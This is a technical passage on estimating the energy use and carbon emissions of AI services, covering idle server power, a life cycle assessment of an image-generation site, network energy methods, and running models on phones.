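The machine used most of this electricity whether or not requests arrived. In ten-minute periods when almost nobody used the model, it still consumed about 0.28 kWh, an average power of 1.68 kW, compared with about 2.2 kW over the whole period. Luccioni and colleagues conclude that keeping the model loaded in memory used roughly three quarters of the energy.

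This makes it possible to split the 4 Wh. Keeping the model loaded took 1,680 ÷ 558 = 3.0 Wh per request, and answering took the remaining 0.95 Wh. If the second part stays constant, the footprint per request depends heavily on traffic:

| Requests per hour | Keeping the model loaded | Answering | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 558 (measured) | 3.0 Wh | 0.95 Wh | 4.0 Wh |
| 279 | 6.0 Wh | 0.95 Wh | 7.0 Wh |
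| 100 | 16.8 Wh | 0.95 Wh | 17.8 Wh |

The BLOOM figure is more than 16 times Google's 0.24 Wh, partly because of BLOOM's low traffic. BLOOM also ran on older chips and uses all its 176 billion parameters for every token, whereas Gemini models activate only a small part of the network for a given prompt. The gap in emissions is wider, at a factor of about 70, but only because the BLOOM figure is based on the local grid and Google's on market-based electricity.

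Handling requests one by one used a lot of energy. To write each token, an accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it does the same reading for one user as for fifty. Batching lets users share that reading. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that once the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer and saves no accelerator time. The paper also cites GPU measurements in which a fixed part accounted for a median of 52% of a request's energy, rising to 79% when traffic was low and answers were short. The BLOOM result fits the upper end of that range.

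### The idle multiplier

An analyst who knows the energy a machine uses while answering requests, but not how much it uses while waiting, can estimate the rest from two numbers. Let P be the machine's power while it serves requests, U the fraction of time it spends serving (its utilisation), and p its idle power as a fraction of P. Over T hours:

serving energy = P × U × T

idle energy = p × P × (1 − U) × T

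Adding the two and dividing by the serving energy gives the number by which to multiply the serving energy:

idle multiplier = 1 + p(1 − U)/U

Each hour of serving comes with (1 − U)/U idle hours, and each idle hour uses p times as much electricity as a serving hour. Llopis-Garcia uses this formula with p = 0.3. A machine in use half the time has one idle hour for each serving hour, so its multiplier is 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. A machine in use one tenth of the time has nine idle hours for each serving hour, so its multiplier is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7.

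Llopis-Garcia says the 0.3 is an assumption, because no provider publishes the real value. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports measurements of Nvidia's H100 that support it. The GPU drew about 400 watts while answering, 125 watts while idle with a model loaded, and 72 watts with nothing loaded, so p was 0.31 with a model loaded and 0.18 without one.

These readings cover the GPU alone, and whole servers may do worse. On the French cluster that trained BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues measured 64 kW for servers that were on but unused, and another 109 kW once the training started. That gives p = 64 ÷ 173 = 0.37, with no model loaded during the idle measurement. The table shows how much the choice matters:

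| Utilisation | p = 0.18 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 1.30 | 1.37 |
| 25% | 1.54 | 1.90 | 2.11 |
| 10% | 2.62 | 3.70 | 4.33 |

The value of p hardly matters for a busy service, but it changes the result by more than half for a machine in use a tenth of the time. Ignoring idle time altogether causes a much larger error.

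The formula can be used to estimate utilisation from Google's breakdown. Idle machines used 0.02 Wh and active ones 0.20 Wh, which gives a multiplier of 1.10 and, with p = 0.3, implies a utilisation of 75%. Since Google rounds to two decimals, anything from about 70% to 80% would fit. Google's 0.24 Wh already includes the idle energy, so applying the multiplier to it would count that energy twice.

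The 10% for Gemini and the 75% for BLOOM measure different things. Google counts only the energy a machine uses while waiting, whereas Luccioni and colleagues count its baseline power in every hour, including those when it is also answering. If the highest power recorded during the BLOOM trial is taken as the serving power, utilisation was about a third. Idle time by Google's definition would then account for about half the energy, still several times Gemini's share.

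Providers can't remove idle time completely, because they need spare capacity for surges in traffic. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* describes this capacity as necessary to maintain the service level. The modelling study that Garland and Heneghan follow allows 8% for the daily rise and fall in demand and 10% for spare machines in case of failure, about 19% together. Using 19% instead of Google's 10% would raise the energy estimate for the median prompt to about 0.26 Wh.

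Small services have more room to improve. Suppose a company reserves a server for an internal assistant that is busy for two hours a day. If the server stays on all day, it has eleven idle hours for each busy one, and the multiplier is 4.3. If it runs for only ten hours a day, it has four idle hours for each busy one, and the multiplier falls to 2.2. This would nearly halve the assistant's electricity use without changing the model or the number of questions.

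Low utilisation raises hardware emissions per request faster than it raises electricity emissions. If an analyst divides the hardware emissions over working hours only, as in the Moshi example, each request's share rises by a factor of 1/U. At one tenth utilisation that factor is 10, compared with 3.7 for electricity. Switching the server off at night doesn't reduce hardware emissions per request, but sharing it with other users reduces both hardware and electricity emissions per request.

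## Stable Diffusion as an online service: networks and user devices

Google's figure for a Gemini prompt leaves out users' devices and outside networks. Berthelot, Caron and colleagues (2025) counted both in *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services*, a life cycle assessment of a website that generates images with the open model Stable Diffusion. Devices and networks caused 45% of the site's carbon emissions.

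The assessment covers one year, from August 2022 to August 2023, in which the site had 75 million visits. The researchers could estimate visits from web traffic but not requests, so they assumed that half the visits led to one written request each. That gives 37.5 million requests and, at four images per request, 150 million images.

### What the assessment counted

The same team had published the method a year earlier, in *Estimating the Environmental Impact of Generative-AI Services Using an LCA-Based Methodology* (2024). That paper divides the service into five blocks:

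| Block | Quantity | Where the quantity came from | Sharing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| User devices | Length of a visit, mix of phones and computers | Traffic-tracking websites such as Similarweb, general statistics on device use | By time |
| Networks | Gigabytes per visit, by fixed line or mobile | Traffic-tracking websites, general statistics | By gigabytes |
| Web hosting | One ordinary Amazon server | Assumption | By visits |
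| Inference | 1.38 Wh per inference, GPU time | Measurement on a similar server | By GPU time |
| Training | Electricity for each version of the model | Replay of a sample of training steps | By server time |

The 2025 assessment adds data storage as a sixth block. It leaves out training data production, which the researchers found too opaque to analyse.

The researchers took emission factors for electricity from ADEME, for devices and networks from a consortium called NegaOctet, and for data-centre equipment from the open-source project Boavizta, whose data cover manufacture and use but not disposal. For electricity emissions, they used the American average for the data centre and an average based on the visitors' countries for devices and networks.

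The researchers could not access the site's own machines, so they measured inference on a research server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. They do not state whether the 1.38 Wh is for one image or for a request that returns four, but only the per-image reading fits their results. At 1.38 Wh each, generating 150 million images takes 207 MWh and emits 83 tonnes on the 400 g/kWh grid used in earlier examples, excluding cooling. If the figure were per request, inference would emit only 21 tonnes, which is too little for it to be the largest source of carbon, as the 2024 paper reports it is.

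The 1.38 Wh figure is for a 2022 model and may not hold for newer ones. *The Hidden Cost of an Image* (2025) found no earlier study that systematically examined how model design, numerical precision, image size and prompt length together affect energy use.

### Emissions per visit, request and image

The site's emissions for the year were 463 tonnes of CO2e, or 6.2 g per visit, 3.1 g per image and 12.3 g per request. The average per visit includes people who left without making anything.

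The researchers also calculated primary energy, which includes the energy lost in producing electricity, and the depletion of metals and minerals. Devices and networks make up a different share of each:

| Impact | Devices and networks | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 45% | 55% |
| Primary energy | More than 30% | Less than 70% |
| Metals and minerals | More than 85% | Less than 15% |

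Web hosting and data storage were negligible. The researchers merged hosting into inference and storage into training so that their charts would be readable.

The 2024 paper estimated the year's emissions at 360 tonnes. The 2025 estimate is higher partly because the 2024 paper's main calculation counted training only for v1-4 and v1-5, the two model versions the site offered. The 2025 assessment also counts training for the earlier versions they were developed from. It assigns all of this training to one website, although anyone could download the model. This raises the same problem of dividing up training emissions that was described for Mistral Large 2.

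Devices and networks account for about 208 of the 463 tonnes, so the site's operator could cut the total by at most 55% by running the data centre on carbon-free electricity.

In Mistral's assessment, users' equipment accounted for a much smaller share, 3%, largely because the total also includes thousands of tonnes from training a large language model. That 3% is still about 610 tonnes, more than the image site's entire footprint.

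### Charging a visit for the device

The method assigns each visit a share of the device's whole life cycle, in proportion to time:

device emissions = time of visit ÷ lifetime hours of active use × (embodied emissions + lifetime electricity × grid carbon intensity)

Active use means the hours when someone is using the device. A laptop spends most of its life closed or on standby, and the formula spreads the emissions of those hours over the active ones. Here are two invented devices, both on the 400 g grid:

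| | Laptop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Making, transporting and scrapping it | 200 kg | 60 kg |
| Active use over its life | 5,000 hours | 4,380 hours |
| Electricity over its life | 150 kWh, or 60 kg | 13 kWh, or 5 kg |
| Emissions per active hour | 52 g | 15 g |
| Emissions for a five-minute visit | 4.3 g | 1.2 g |

The assessment's 208 tonnes for devices and networks come to 2.8 g per visit, which is plausible for a visit of a few minutes.

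Manufacture accounts for about three quarters of the laptop's emissions and more than nine tenths of the phone's. In the first worked example, a minute of laptop use emitted 0.20 g, counting only electricity. Including manufacture raises this to 0.87 g, more than the 0.61 g for everything else in that example. These figures depend heavily on how much people use their devices. If the owner used the laptop for twice as many hours over the same five years, its emissions per active hour would fall from 52 g to 32 g.

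Berthelot and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers have little influence over users' devices, but they include them because a new kind of online service adds to the total use of digital equipment. One can reasonably object that visitors already owned their phones and laptops and might have spent the same five minutes on another site. The study of Ecosia's shopping recommendations left out the user's device on similar grounds.

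That reasoning supports including devices in a footprint of the whole service, but it doesn't mean that a visitor saves 1 to 4 g of device emissions by skipping one image, because the laptop has already been made. New AI services could cause extra manufacturing if they led people to replace their devices sooner. Arcep sees no large effect so far, since data centres do most of the computing, but warns that this could change if companies move more of it onto users' devices.

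### How far the 45% depends on the visitors

The 45% depends strongly on how long people stayed on the site and how many of them asked for images, but nobody measured either on the site itself. A rough breakdown of the 463 tonnes makes it possible to test the effect of each.

Jay's doctoral thesis, *A Versatile Methodology for Assessing the Electricity Consumption and Environmental Footprint* (2024), attributes 10% of the earlier 360 tonnes to training. Those 36 tonnes cover two versions of the model, so 60 tonnes is a reasonable guess for all of them, which leaves 195 tonnes for inference. Devices probably account for more emissions than networks. Arcep reports that devices caused 50% of the carbon footprint of digital technology in France in 2022 and networks only 4%, though France's low-carbon electricity reduces the share of networks. The table is based on the assumption that devices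 account for three quarters of the 208 tonnes, and shows the combined share of devices and networks in the site's emissions.

| Average visit | A quarter of visits lead to a request | Half do (as assumed) | All do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 45% | 34% | 22% |
| As assessed | 57% | 45% | 32% |
| Twice as long | 70% | 59% | 45% |

The share ranges from 22% to 70%, but the extremes are unlikely. People who stay longer probably make more images, and when visit length and the number of images rise or fall together, the share stays at 45%. For visits of the assessed length, total emissions range from 366 tonnes if a quarter of visits lead to a request to 658 tonnes if all do, while emissions per image fall from 4.9 g to 2.2 g. The site's operator could resolve this uncertainty by counting requests in its logs.

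The assessment may also undercount inference. The 2024 formula includes a GPU's electricity only while it generates images, and it assumes that the GPU is busy 40% of the time. The idle hours raise only each image's share of manufacturing emissions. If an idle GPU draws 30% of its working power, as in the earlier idle multiplier, counting those hours would raise the estimate of inference electricity by 45%. If the 2025 figures also omit idle electricity, the corrected total would be about 550 tonnes, and the share from devices and networks would fall to 38%.

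The 2024 paper tested the effect of GPU utilisation and found little above 20%. But the test covered only the service's share of manufacturing emissions, so it could not have revealed the missing electricity.

### Metal depletion

The 2024 paper estimates the site's depletion of metals and minerals for the year at 4.64 kg of antimony equivalent, the unit Mistral also uses. Manufacturing 5,659 smartphones would cause about the same depletion.

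Most of the metal depletion comes from users' devices because their screens and batteries need a variety of metals, and because each visitor uses their own device while many visitors share a GPU. Cleaner electricity does little to reduce metal depletion. Keeping equipment in use for longer does much more, and Berthelot and colleagues call it one of the most direct ways to reduce both metal use and embodied emissions.

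However, the share of more than 85% is probably too high. The researchers lacked adequate data on GPUs and estimated their impact with a method designed for ordinary processors, which they say underestimates it. A comparison with Mistral's figures suggests that the underestimate may be large. The 2024 paper gives 0.067 mg of antimony equivalent for one use of the image site. More than 90% of that comes from devices, networks and web hosting, which leaves less than 0.007 mg for inference and training. Mistral reports 0.16 mg, more than 20 times as much, for a single text answer, excluding the user's device.

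The two assessments may differ in other ways, and generating a 400-token answer does not need the same hardware as generating four images. But if the data centre's true impact were five times as high as estimated, the share of devices and networks would fall from 85% to 53%, and at twenty times it would fall to 22%. ADEME's 2026 assessments of graphics cards could make the estimate more reliable.

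### The dispute over network energy

Berthelot and colleagues calculate network emissions by multiplying the gigabytes a visit transfers by a factor for fixed or mobile networks. This is the average method, in which the factor is a network's total impact divided by its total traffic. *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* uses the same method for the electricity that automated software testing consumes.

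Published figures for the electricity used to transfer data vary widely. Scope3, a company that calculates the emissions of advertising, gives 16.5 Wh per gigabyte for fixed networks in *Data transfer*, plus 2.1 g of CO2e for making the equipment. For mobile networks, it cites a review that found values from 100 to 1,000 Wh per gigabyte. The Carbon Trust, a British climate advisory body, chose 100 for its report on video streaming.

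Critics object to using kWh/GB at all. Van der Berg (2023), in *kWh/GB should be banned and the IETF should warn against its use*, appealed to the engineers who write the internet's technical standards. A later message, *Network Equipment Energy Efficiency Metric*, quotes him as saying that "traffic and energy use are in no way and have never been related."

Measurements on fixed lines largely support him. *Just measure it* (Malmodin, 2023) found that the power used by a household's fibre modem and router typically varied by only about 1%, even during streaming. Downloading more than 180 gigabytes an hour added 0.3 watts by cable and 2.5 to 5.5 watts over Wi-Fi. *Energy Proportionality* (Manner, 2025) reports that network switches behave similarly. Ericsson's *ICT energy evolution* reports that data traffic grew about 80-fold between 2007 and 2023, while the electricity used by digital technology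 grew only 1.4-fold. Ericsson sells network equipment, but its figures agree with the household measurements.

An average factor therefore soon goes out of date. By Ericsson's figures, electricity use per unit of traffic fell about 57-fold in sixteen years, so an old factor can greatly overstate the energy used by a transfer today. Analysys Mason (2026) warns of a related mistake, in which telecoms companies advertise falling energy use per unit of traffic while their total consumption rises.

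Mobile networks are different, Manner points out, because operators build them in layers, with some cells for basic coverage and others for extra capacity. When demand is low, operators can put the capacity cells partly or entirely to sleep, which saves 50% to 100% of those cells' power. Extra traffic can therefore increase energy use by keeping a cell from sleeping. Much of the consumption is still fixed. A typical urban base station can draw about 3.5 kW while idle, so three operators covering the same streets can together draw about 10.5 kW.

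Berthelot and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They note that a service's traffic may have little effect on electricity use unless it is large enough to force an upgrade or mostly travels over mobile networks. Arcep finds no sign that generative AI is straining fixed networks, but leaves open whether it will strain mobile networks in the medium term, partly because users of AI services may upload more data than today's networks are designed for.

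An alternative is the power model, which the Carbon Trust described in its streaming report. It assigns each user a share of the network's constant power for as long as they are connected and adds a small amount for the data they transfer. Malmodin's study estimates one household's share of network electricity at 295 kWh a year, or a constant 34 watts.

The next table applies these methods to a five-minute visit that transfers 10 megabytes, an invented but plausible amount for a web page and four small images. It covers only electricity, from the 400 g grid.

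| Method | Energy per visit | Emissions per visit | Emissions for 75 million visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, fixed line (16.5 Wh per gigabyte) | 0.17 Wh | 0.07 g | 5 t |
| Average, mobile (100 Wh per gigabyte) | 1.0 Wh | 0.40 g | 30 t |
| Power model (34 watts for five minutes) | 2.8 Wh | 1.1 g | 84 t |
| Marginal, fixed line | Close to zero | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The marginal row uses Malmodin's Wi-Fi measurement. An extra 5.5 watts at 180 gigabytes an hour is 0.03 Wh per gigabyte, or 0.0003 Wh for this visit. This estimate assumes that the extra traffic does not change the power use of the operator's equipment.

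For the image site, the power model gives an estimate 17 times as high as the fixed-line average does, because the site keeps people connected for minutes while sending them very little data. The two methods agree at about 2 gigabytes an hour, roughly the data rate of a video stream, and above that rate the power model gives the lower figure. The power model also depends on an arbitrary choice of how many hours a day to spread the household's 295 kWh over. Spreading it over six hours online instead of all 24 would raise the visit's share from 1.1 g to 4.5 g.

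The marginal figure, which is practically zero, is the right one for a person deciding whether to generate an image over a home connection. As with training, the marginal figure does not work for a complete inventory, because hardly anyone would then report the network's constant power. An inventory therefore needs a rule for allocating that power, and it should list the gigabytes and minutes behind the result so that readers can apply a different rule.

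Companies disagree about which rule to use. Scope3 dropped the power model for measurements from October 2025 onward to follow an advertising industry standard. Green Coding's *How to Measure and Act on Network Carbon Emissions in Green Software* compares both methods and argues that software developers should see some figure for network emissions, citing an estimate that data transfers cause about 23% of the digital sector's emissions. Arcep's figure for France is only 4%. France's low-carbon electricity explains some of the gap, because most network emissions come from electricity use, but probably not all of it.

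### Estimating training energy from a sample of steps

Stable Diffusion's developers trained the model on 32 servers. Repeating the full training would have been too expensive, so Berthelot and colleagues reran a small part of it. Training consists of many near-identical steps, and in each one the model processes a batch of images and adjusts its parameters. If every step uses about the same energy, measuring a few thousand steps is enough to estimate the energy used by the rest.

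Jay describes the procedure in her thesis. She ran the training program on one server with the original batch size and a collection of 833 captioned pictures of Pokémon. An external power meter recorded the electricity. She fitted a straight line to 61 runs of 7 to 3,500 steps, then tested it on six longer runs of 5,000 to 6,500 steps. For images of 512 by 512 pixels, the result was:

energy in kWh = 0.00178 × number of steps + 0.0164

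The line fitted the measurements almost perfectly. Version v1-5 took 595,000 steps, which gives 1,060 kWh per server and 33,900 kWh for all 32. Version v1-4 took 225,000 steps and 12,800 kWh. Smaller images of 256 by 256 pixels needed only 0.00053 kWh per step, less than a third as much. For v1-1, which used both sizes, the estimate is 15,000 kWh. (The published table lists 1,940 steps at the larger size for v1-1, but the total only works with 194,000.)

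The estimate for v1-5 extrapolates to a run about 90 times longer than the longest test. It also assumes that each of the 32 servers used as much energy as the one in the experiment, and it does not include measurements of the network between them. The method works only when developers publish the number of steps and the hardware, as Stable Diffusion's did, so outsiders cannot use it for most commercial models.

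The researchers also compared the external meter with the two methods that most measuring tools use. One is an estimate from the GPUs' rated power, the maximum that the manufacturer specifies. They expected this estimate to be too low because it ignores the processors, memory and fans, but for v1-1 it was 6% too high. The GPUs drew well below their rated power even when busy, which more than offset the omitted parts. These errors may not nearly cancel on another server, as the researchers found that the method's accuracy depended on the hardware and the workload.

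Software readings of the power sensors in the GPUs and processors were about 20% below the external meter's, and Berthelot and colleagues report a 25% difference for the whole training run. They suggest that the error grows with the number of steps, but a constant percentage error would not. A simpler explanation is that both numbers describe the same gap. If the software reads 80 when the meter reads 100, the software is 20% below the meter, and the meter is 25% above the software.

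Software meters can also read too high. On a small Nvidia computer designed for robots and other devices, Jay found that the built-in software's power reading differed from an external meter's by almost a third, and the software appears to have overstated the power. Analysts therefore can't apply a single correction factor to every software reading.

For the image site, though, these errors matter less than the assumptions about visitors. If training accounts for about 60 tonnes, a 25% error in that figure changes the total by 15 tonnes, or 3%, while counting all visits instead of half adds 195 tonnes.

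## Models that run on the user's phone or laptop

Visitors to the image site used their phones and laptops only to reach a model in a data centre. Many devices can now run a language model themselves, usually a small one. When they do, the request never leaves the device, which changes most lines in the inventory.

| Emission source | Model in a data centre | Model on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A share per request | A share per request |
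| Computing | Accelerators and their host | The phone's own chip and memory |
| Idle capacity | Servers reserved for the service | The model held ready in the phone's memory, plus any servers the provider keeps for harder requests |
| Cooling and power losses | PUE | Charger losses and standby power |
| Networks | Every request and answer | One download of the model, then updates |
| User device | Screen, radio, a share of manufacture | Screen, a share of manufacture |
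| Servers and building | A share of manufacture and construction | Little or nothing |

Downloading the model can use a lot of energy. A model with 4 billion parameters, compressed to about 4 bits each, is about 2.9 GB. At the 16.5 Wh per gigabyte that Scope3 uses for fixed networks, downloading it takes 48 Wh, about as much as a phone uses in five days. By the marginal method, the same download over a home connection uses almost no energy.

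### The charger

Google engineers estimated that machine learning used at most 3% of a phone's energy in 2021, before language models were common on phones. That is 0.28 Wh of the 9.28 Wh a typical phone uses each day. Across four phone models, the main chip and its memory took 36% of the energy on average, and the screen and radios took more than half. The engineers measured each processor's share of the energy used by a Pixel 6's main chip. They then assumed that machine learning accounted for a tenth of the main processor's energy and a quarter of the energy of the graphics and AI processors, both of which they consider generous.

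Chargers used about twice as much energy as the phones themselves. The engineers express this with a measure modelled on PUE:

charger PUE = (phone energy + charging losses + energy drawn once the phone is full + standby energy of every plugged-in charger) ÷ phone energy

On average, Google's phones spent 1.8 hours a day charging and 5.0 hours sitting on the charger fully charged. For the other 17.2 hours, the charger was empty. The engineers bought five wired and five wireless chargers and measured them with a portable power meter. An empty wired charger drew 34 milliwatts and an empty wireless one 363. With a full phone attached, the averages were 361 and 2,454 milliwatts. This gives the following daily totals for one charger of an older type:

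| Wh per day | Wired | Wireless |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 9.28 | 9.28 |
| Lost while charging | 3.61 | 6.83 |
| Phone full but still on the charger | 1.82 | 12.35 |
| Charger empty | 0.58 | 6.24 |
| Total | 15.29 | 34.70 |
| Charger PUE | 1.65 | 3.74 |

Many people leave several chargers plugged in. The engineers assume 2.7 chargers per phone, 42% of them wireless and half of a newer, more efficient type. On top of the 9.28 Wh the phone uses each day, the charger in use adds 12.81 Wh and the 1.7 spare ones add 7.03 Wh, so the charger PUE is (9.28 + 12.81 + 7.03) ÷ 9.28 = 3.14. With a single charger, it would be about 2.4.

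According to one study, a computation on a phone can emit up to 25 times as much as the same computation in the cloud, even if the computation itself takes the same energy. Part of the gap comes from overhead, which multiplies energy use by 3.1 for the phone and 1.10 for a cloud data centre. Another part comes from the power supply, because a cloud company can move work to a site with clean electricity. The study cites emissions of 74 g per kWh for Google's power in Oklahoma, against a world average of 475 g. Together, these two factors explain a gap of about 18 times, not the full 25.

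The low figure for Oklahoma depends on renewable power that Google bought, so the usual objections to market-based accounting apply. Another problem is that most of the charger overhead does not depend on what the phone computes. An AI request drains the battery a little further, and the only extra loss is from charging, which multiplies the energy by about 1.4 for the engineers' mix of chargers. If the phone and the data centre are on the same grid, the gap from overheads is therefore 1.4 ÷ 1.10, or about 1.3. The factor of 3.1 is suitable for a full inventory of phone use, and 1.4 for deciding where to run a request.

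### Phone, edge server or data centre

An edge server is a small data centre close to the user, for example beside a mobile mast. *GreenScale* (Kim, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares running a request on the phone, on an edge server and in a data centre. For each option, its model counts the energy used for computing, for sending the data (through the phone's radio, the mast and the routers) and by the machines that wait while another one does the work. It multiplies each amount by the carbon intensity of the grid that supplies it, then adds a share of embodied emissions by time, as in the earlier examples. The carbon intensity for the phone depends on where and when the owner charges it. Because the model counts waiting machines, a request that runs on the phone still carries a share of the emissions from any servers the developer keeps waiting.

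The next table is a worked example for one invented request. It takes 2 seconds on the phone, 1 second on the edge server and 1.5 seconds in the data centre, including the time to send it.

| | Phone | Edge server | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used by the phone | 10 J | 1.5 J | 2 J |
| Energy used by networks and servers | 1 J | 6.5 J | 4.5 J |
| Emissions, everything at 400 g/kWh | 1.22 mg | 0.89 mg | 0.72 mg |
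| Emissions, phone charged at 100 g/kWh | 0.39 mg | 0.76 mg | 0.56 mg |
| The same, plus a share of the phone's manufacture | 8.0 mg | 4.6 mg | 6.3 mg |

With everything on the same grid, the data centre emits least. As the phone's electricity gets cleaner, the phone overtakes the edge server at 259 g per kWh and the data centre at 175 g, because 10 × 175 + 1 × 400 equals 2 × 175 + 4.5 × 400. The ranking changes again in the last row, which spreads the 60 kg phone from the previous section over its 4,380 hours of active use. That adds 3.8 mg per second, whether the phone is computing or waiting, so the fastest option wins. (The row leaves out the manufacture of servers, which many users share.)

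Kim and colleagues found similar reversals with a 2018 phone, a Pixel 3, and rented Amazon servers. MobileNet, a small program that recognises images, had the lowest emissions on the phone. ResNet, which receives the same 150-kilobyte image but does 13 times as much arithmetic, had the lowest emissions in the data centre. When the owner charged the phone only while renewable power was available, the phone's emissions fell by 61% and it became the lowest-emission option for ResNet too. With a higher estimate of embodied emissions, the lowest-emission option for MobileNet changed from the phone to the edge server. For another image program, an unstable network changed it from the edge server to the phone.

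Text takes little energy to send. For BERT, a language model that received about one kilobyte per request, running the model in the data centre emitted the least carbon. Chatbot questions are also short, and chatbot models need far more computing than BERT, so running them in the data centre should also emit the least.

### Energy per token on phones and desktops

Few researchers report energy per token on phones, because most phones don't let software read the power of individual chips. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) reports energy per token only for a graphics card and a separate AI chip, and uses battery drain for phones. *Millie 2* (2026), on running a 177-billion-parameter model on phones, reports that a battery fell from 75% to 40% on a phone that displays charge only in steps of five points.

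*Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed measurements for a model with 4 billion parameters that operates apps by reading the screen and choosing the next tap. Each step has about 648 tokens of input and 14 of output. On a OnePlus 13T running on battery, a step used 15.1 J above idle with the fastest standard software and 10.1 J with the paper's own software. Both ran on the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip designed for AI. The graphics processor needed about 33 to 36 J and the ordinary processor 86 J. At 10.1 J per step, a hundred steps would use 0.28 Wh, as much as Google's upper limit for all machine learning on a phone in a day.

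Keeping the model loaded between tasks also used energy. With the screen off, the phone drew 0.25 watts without the model and 0.76 watts with it loaded, because the software kept the NPU awake. The app kept the model loaded for five minutes after each task, which used as much energy as 12 to 15 steps, so a five-step task used more energy after it finished than while it ran. When Chen and colleagues let the NPU sleep with the model still in memory, standby power fell to 0.22 watts.

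Energy per output token varies widely with the size of the model:

| Where | Model | Energy per output token | How calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (*Tandem*) | 4 billion parameters, 4 bits each | About 0.4 J | 9 watts × 44 milliseconds |
| Desktop Mac | 27 billion parameters, 16 bits each | Up to 15 J | Peak power ÷ speed |
| Shared Nvidia servers | Large commercial models | About 7 J | Estimate from the literature, with cooling |

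The Mac figure comes from *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026), which uses power and speed figures published by Apple. Adolf calculates that a 500-token answer takes about 2 Wh, six times OpenAI's average for a ChatGPT query. Compressing the model to 4 bits would cut this by a factor of three or four, removing much of the difference. The server figure is the one used in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), where questions took 5.9 to 10.3 Wh on a Mac and an estimated 1.6 Wh in the cloud. The cloud models were different from those run on the Mac, and their servers were not metered.

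*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compares identical models running on an Apple M4 Max, a chip for laptops and desktops, and on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU. Handling one request at a time, the B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max. Cloud chips gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule when they handled 64 requests at once as when they handled one. If both advantages combine, a busy server is 18 to 46 times as efficient as the M4 Max. The measurements cover only the accelerators, but adding 10% for cooling and 10% for idle machines would hardly change the result.

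The data centre's energy advantage shrinks when few people share the server. In *Prima.cpp (2025)*, a data-centre machine with eight GPUs used only 28% less energy than a group of home devices running the model together.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also calculated that sending easy questions to small models on Macs would use 64% less energy than sending every question to a 235-billion-parameter model in the cloud, assuming software picks the right model 80% of the time. They attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models. Based on their measurements, a provider would probably save more energy by running those models on its own shared servers.

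Running a model on a phone increases the phone's energy use modestly. In *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu et al., 2026), a phone polishing a piece of text drew about 1.4 times as much power when it ran the model itself as when a cloud server did the work, so most of the power went to the screen and other parts that would have been on in either case. Slowing the NPU and memory cut those components' power by 44%, and the model still wrote more than 10 tokens a second, faster than most people read. In *CO2-Meter* (Fu, Fan and Jiang, 2025), which tested a voice assistant on two small computer boards, the language model used an even smaller share of the energy, 2% to 12%, while the display used more than 55%. An inventory that counts only the model's computing would therefore miss most of the electricity.

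### The parts that carbon models omit

Tools that estimate emissions from manufacturing computing equipment usually cover chips, which account for a much smaller share of those emissions in a phone or watch than in a server. In *IoTCO2*, Faiz, Attari and colleagues (2024) added the casing, circuit board, battery, screen, sensors and transport, and checked their totals against Google's reports for three products.

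| kg of CO2e | Pixel 6 Pro phone | Pixel Watch 2 | Chromecast TV stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main chip | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Other chips, such as modem and power control | 23.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Memory and storage | 11.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Circuit board | 14.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Battery or power supply | 16.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Casing | 4.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Screen and other parts | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Total of the parts | 78.3 | 17.2 | 10.9 |
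| Google's figure | 77.9 | 17.4 | 11.1 |

(The paper gives totals of 76.8 kg for the phone and 10.4 kg for the TV stick, but its figures for the parts add up to the totals above, which are closer to Google's.) A tool that covered only chips would miss half of the phone's emissions, 55% of the watch's and almost three quarters of the TV stick's.

Faiz and colleagues also allocate manufacturing emissions by time, but separately for each part, so a request that doesn't use the camera is assigned none of the emissions from making it. This greatly reduces the manufacturing share for one step of the app-operating model, which takes 1.24 seconds. The step's electricity emits 1.6 mg on the 400 g grid, including charging losses. Assigning it a share of the whole phone's 60 kg of manufacturing emissions adds 4.7 mg. Counting only the main chip and working memory, which make up about 14% of the Pixel's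 emissions, would add 0.7 mg instead.

When they counted the manufacture of the whole phone, the researchers estimated that embodied emissions made up 87% of its total over three years, assuming it used British electricity and only ran AI models. They also give 39.7% for the watch and 91% for the TV stick, but say that electricity accounts for most of the TV stick's emissions, so the two figures are probably swapped.

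### Charging AI for a phone that people already own

The objection that visitors to the image site already owned their devices also applies to a model on the phone, and it is right for a single request. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge (2025)* takes this idea much further by proposing to train large models on the spare capacity of people's devices. It calculates that moving the work of an Nvidia H100 to enough smartphones to match its computing power would cut total emissions eightfold, and that moving it to laptops would cut them fourfold.

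The calculation treats equal computing power as equal work, which is doubtful. Google's engineers estimated the energy for training one tiny model on phones, each of which processed its owner's data and sent back only the changes to the model. This took 567 kJ across phones, networks and servers, roughly 10 to 12 times their estimates of 59 kJ and 47 kJ for a data centre. Most of the phone-based total went to communication and servers. Phones also slow down as they heat up. In the *Tandem* tests, each step took 21% longer after ten minutes of continuous work.

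Adapting an existing model to its owner is more realistic on a phone. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone (2026)* reports an energy use of 0.04 J per training token. Adapting the model to 550 of the owner's records used 44.4 kJ, or 80% of a full battery. On the 400 g/kWh grid, this emits about 7 g of CO2e, including charging losses.

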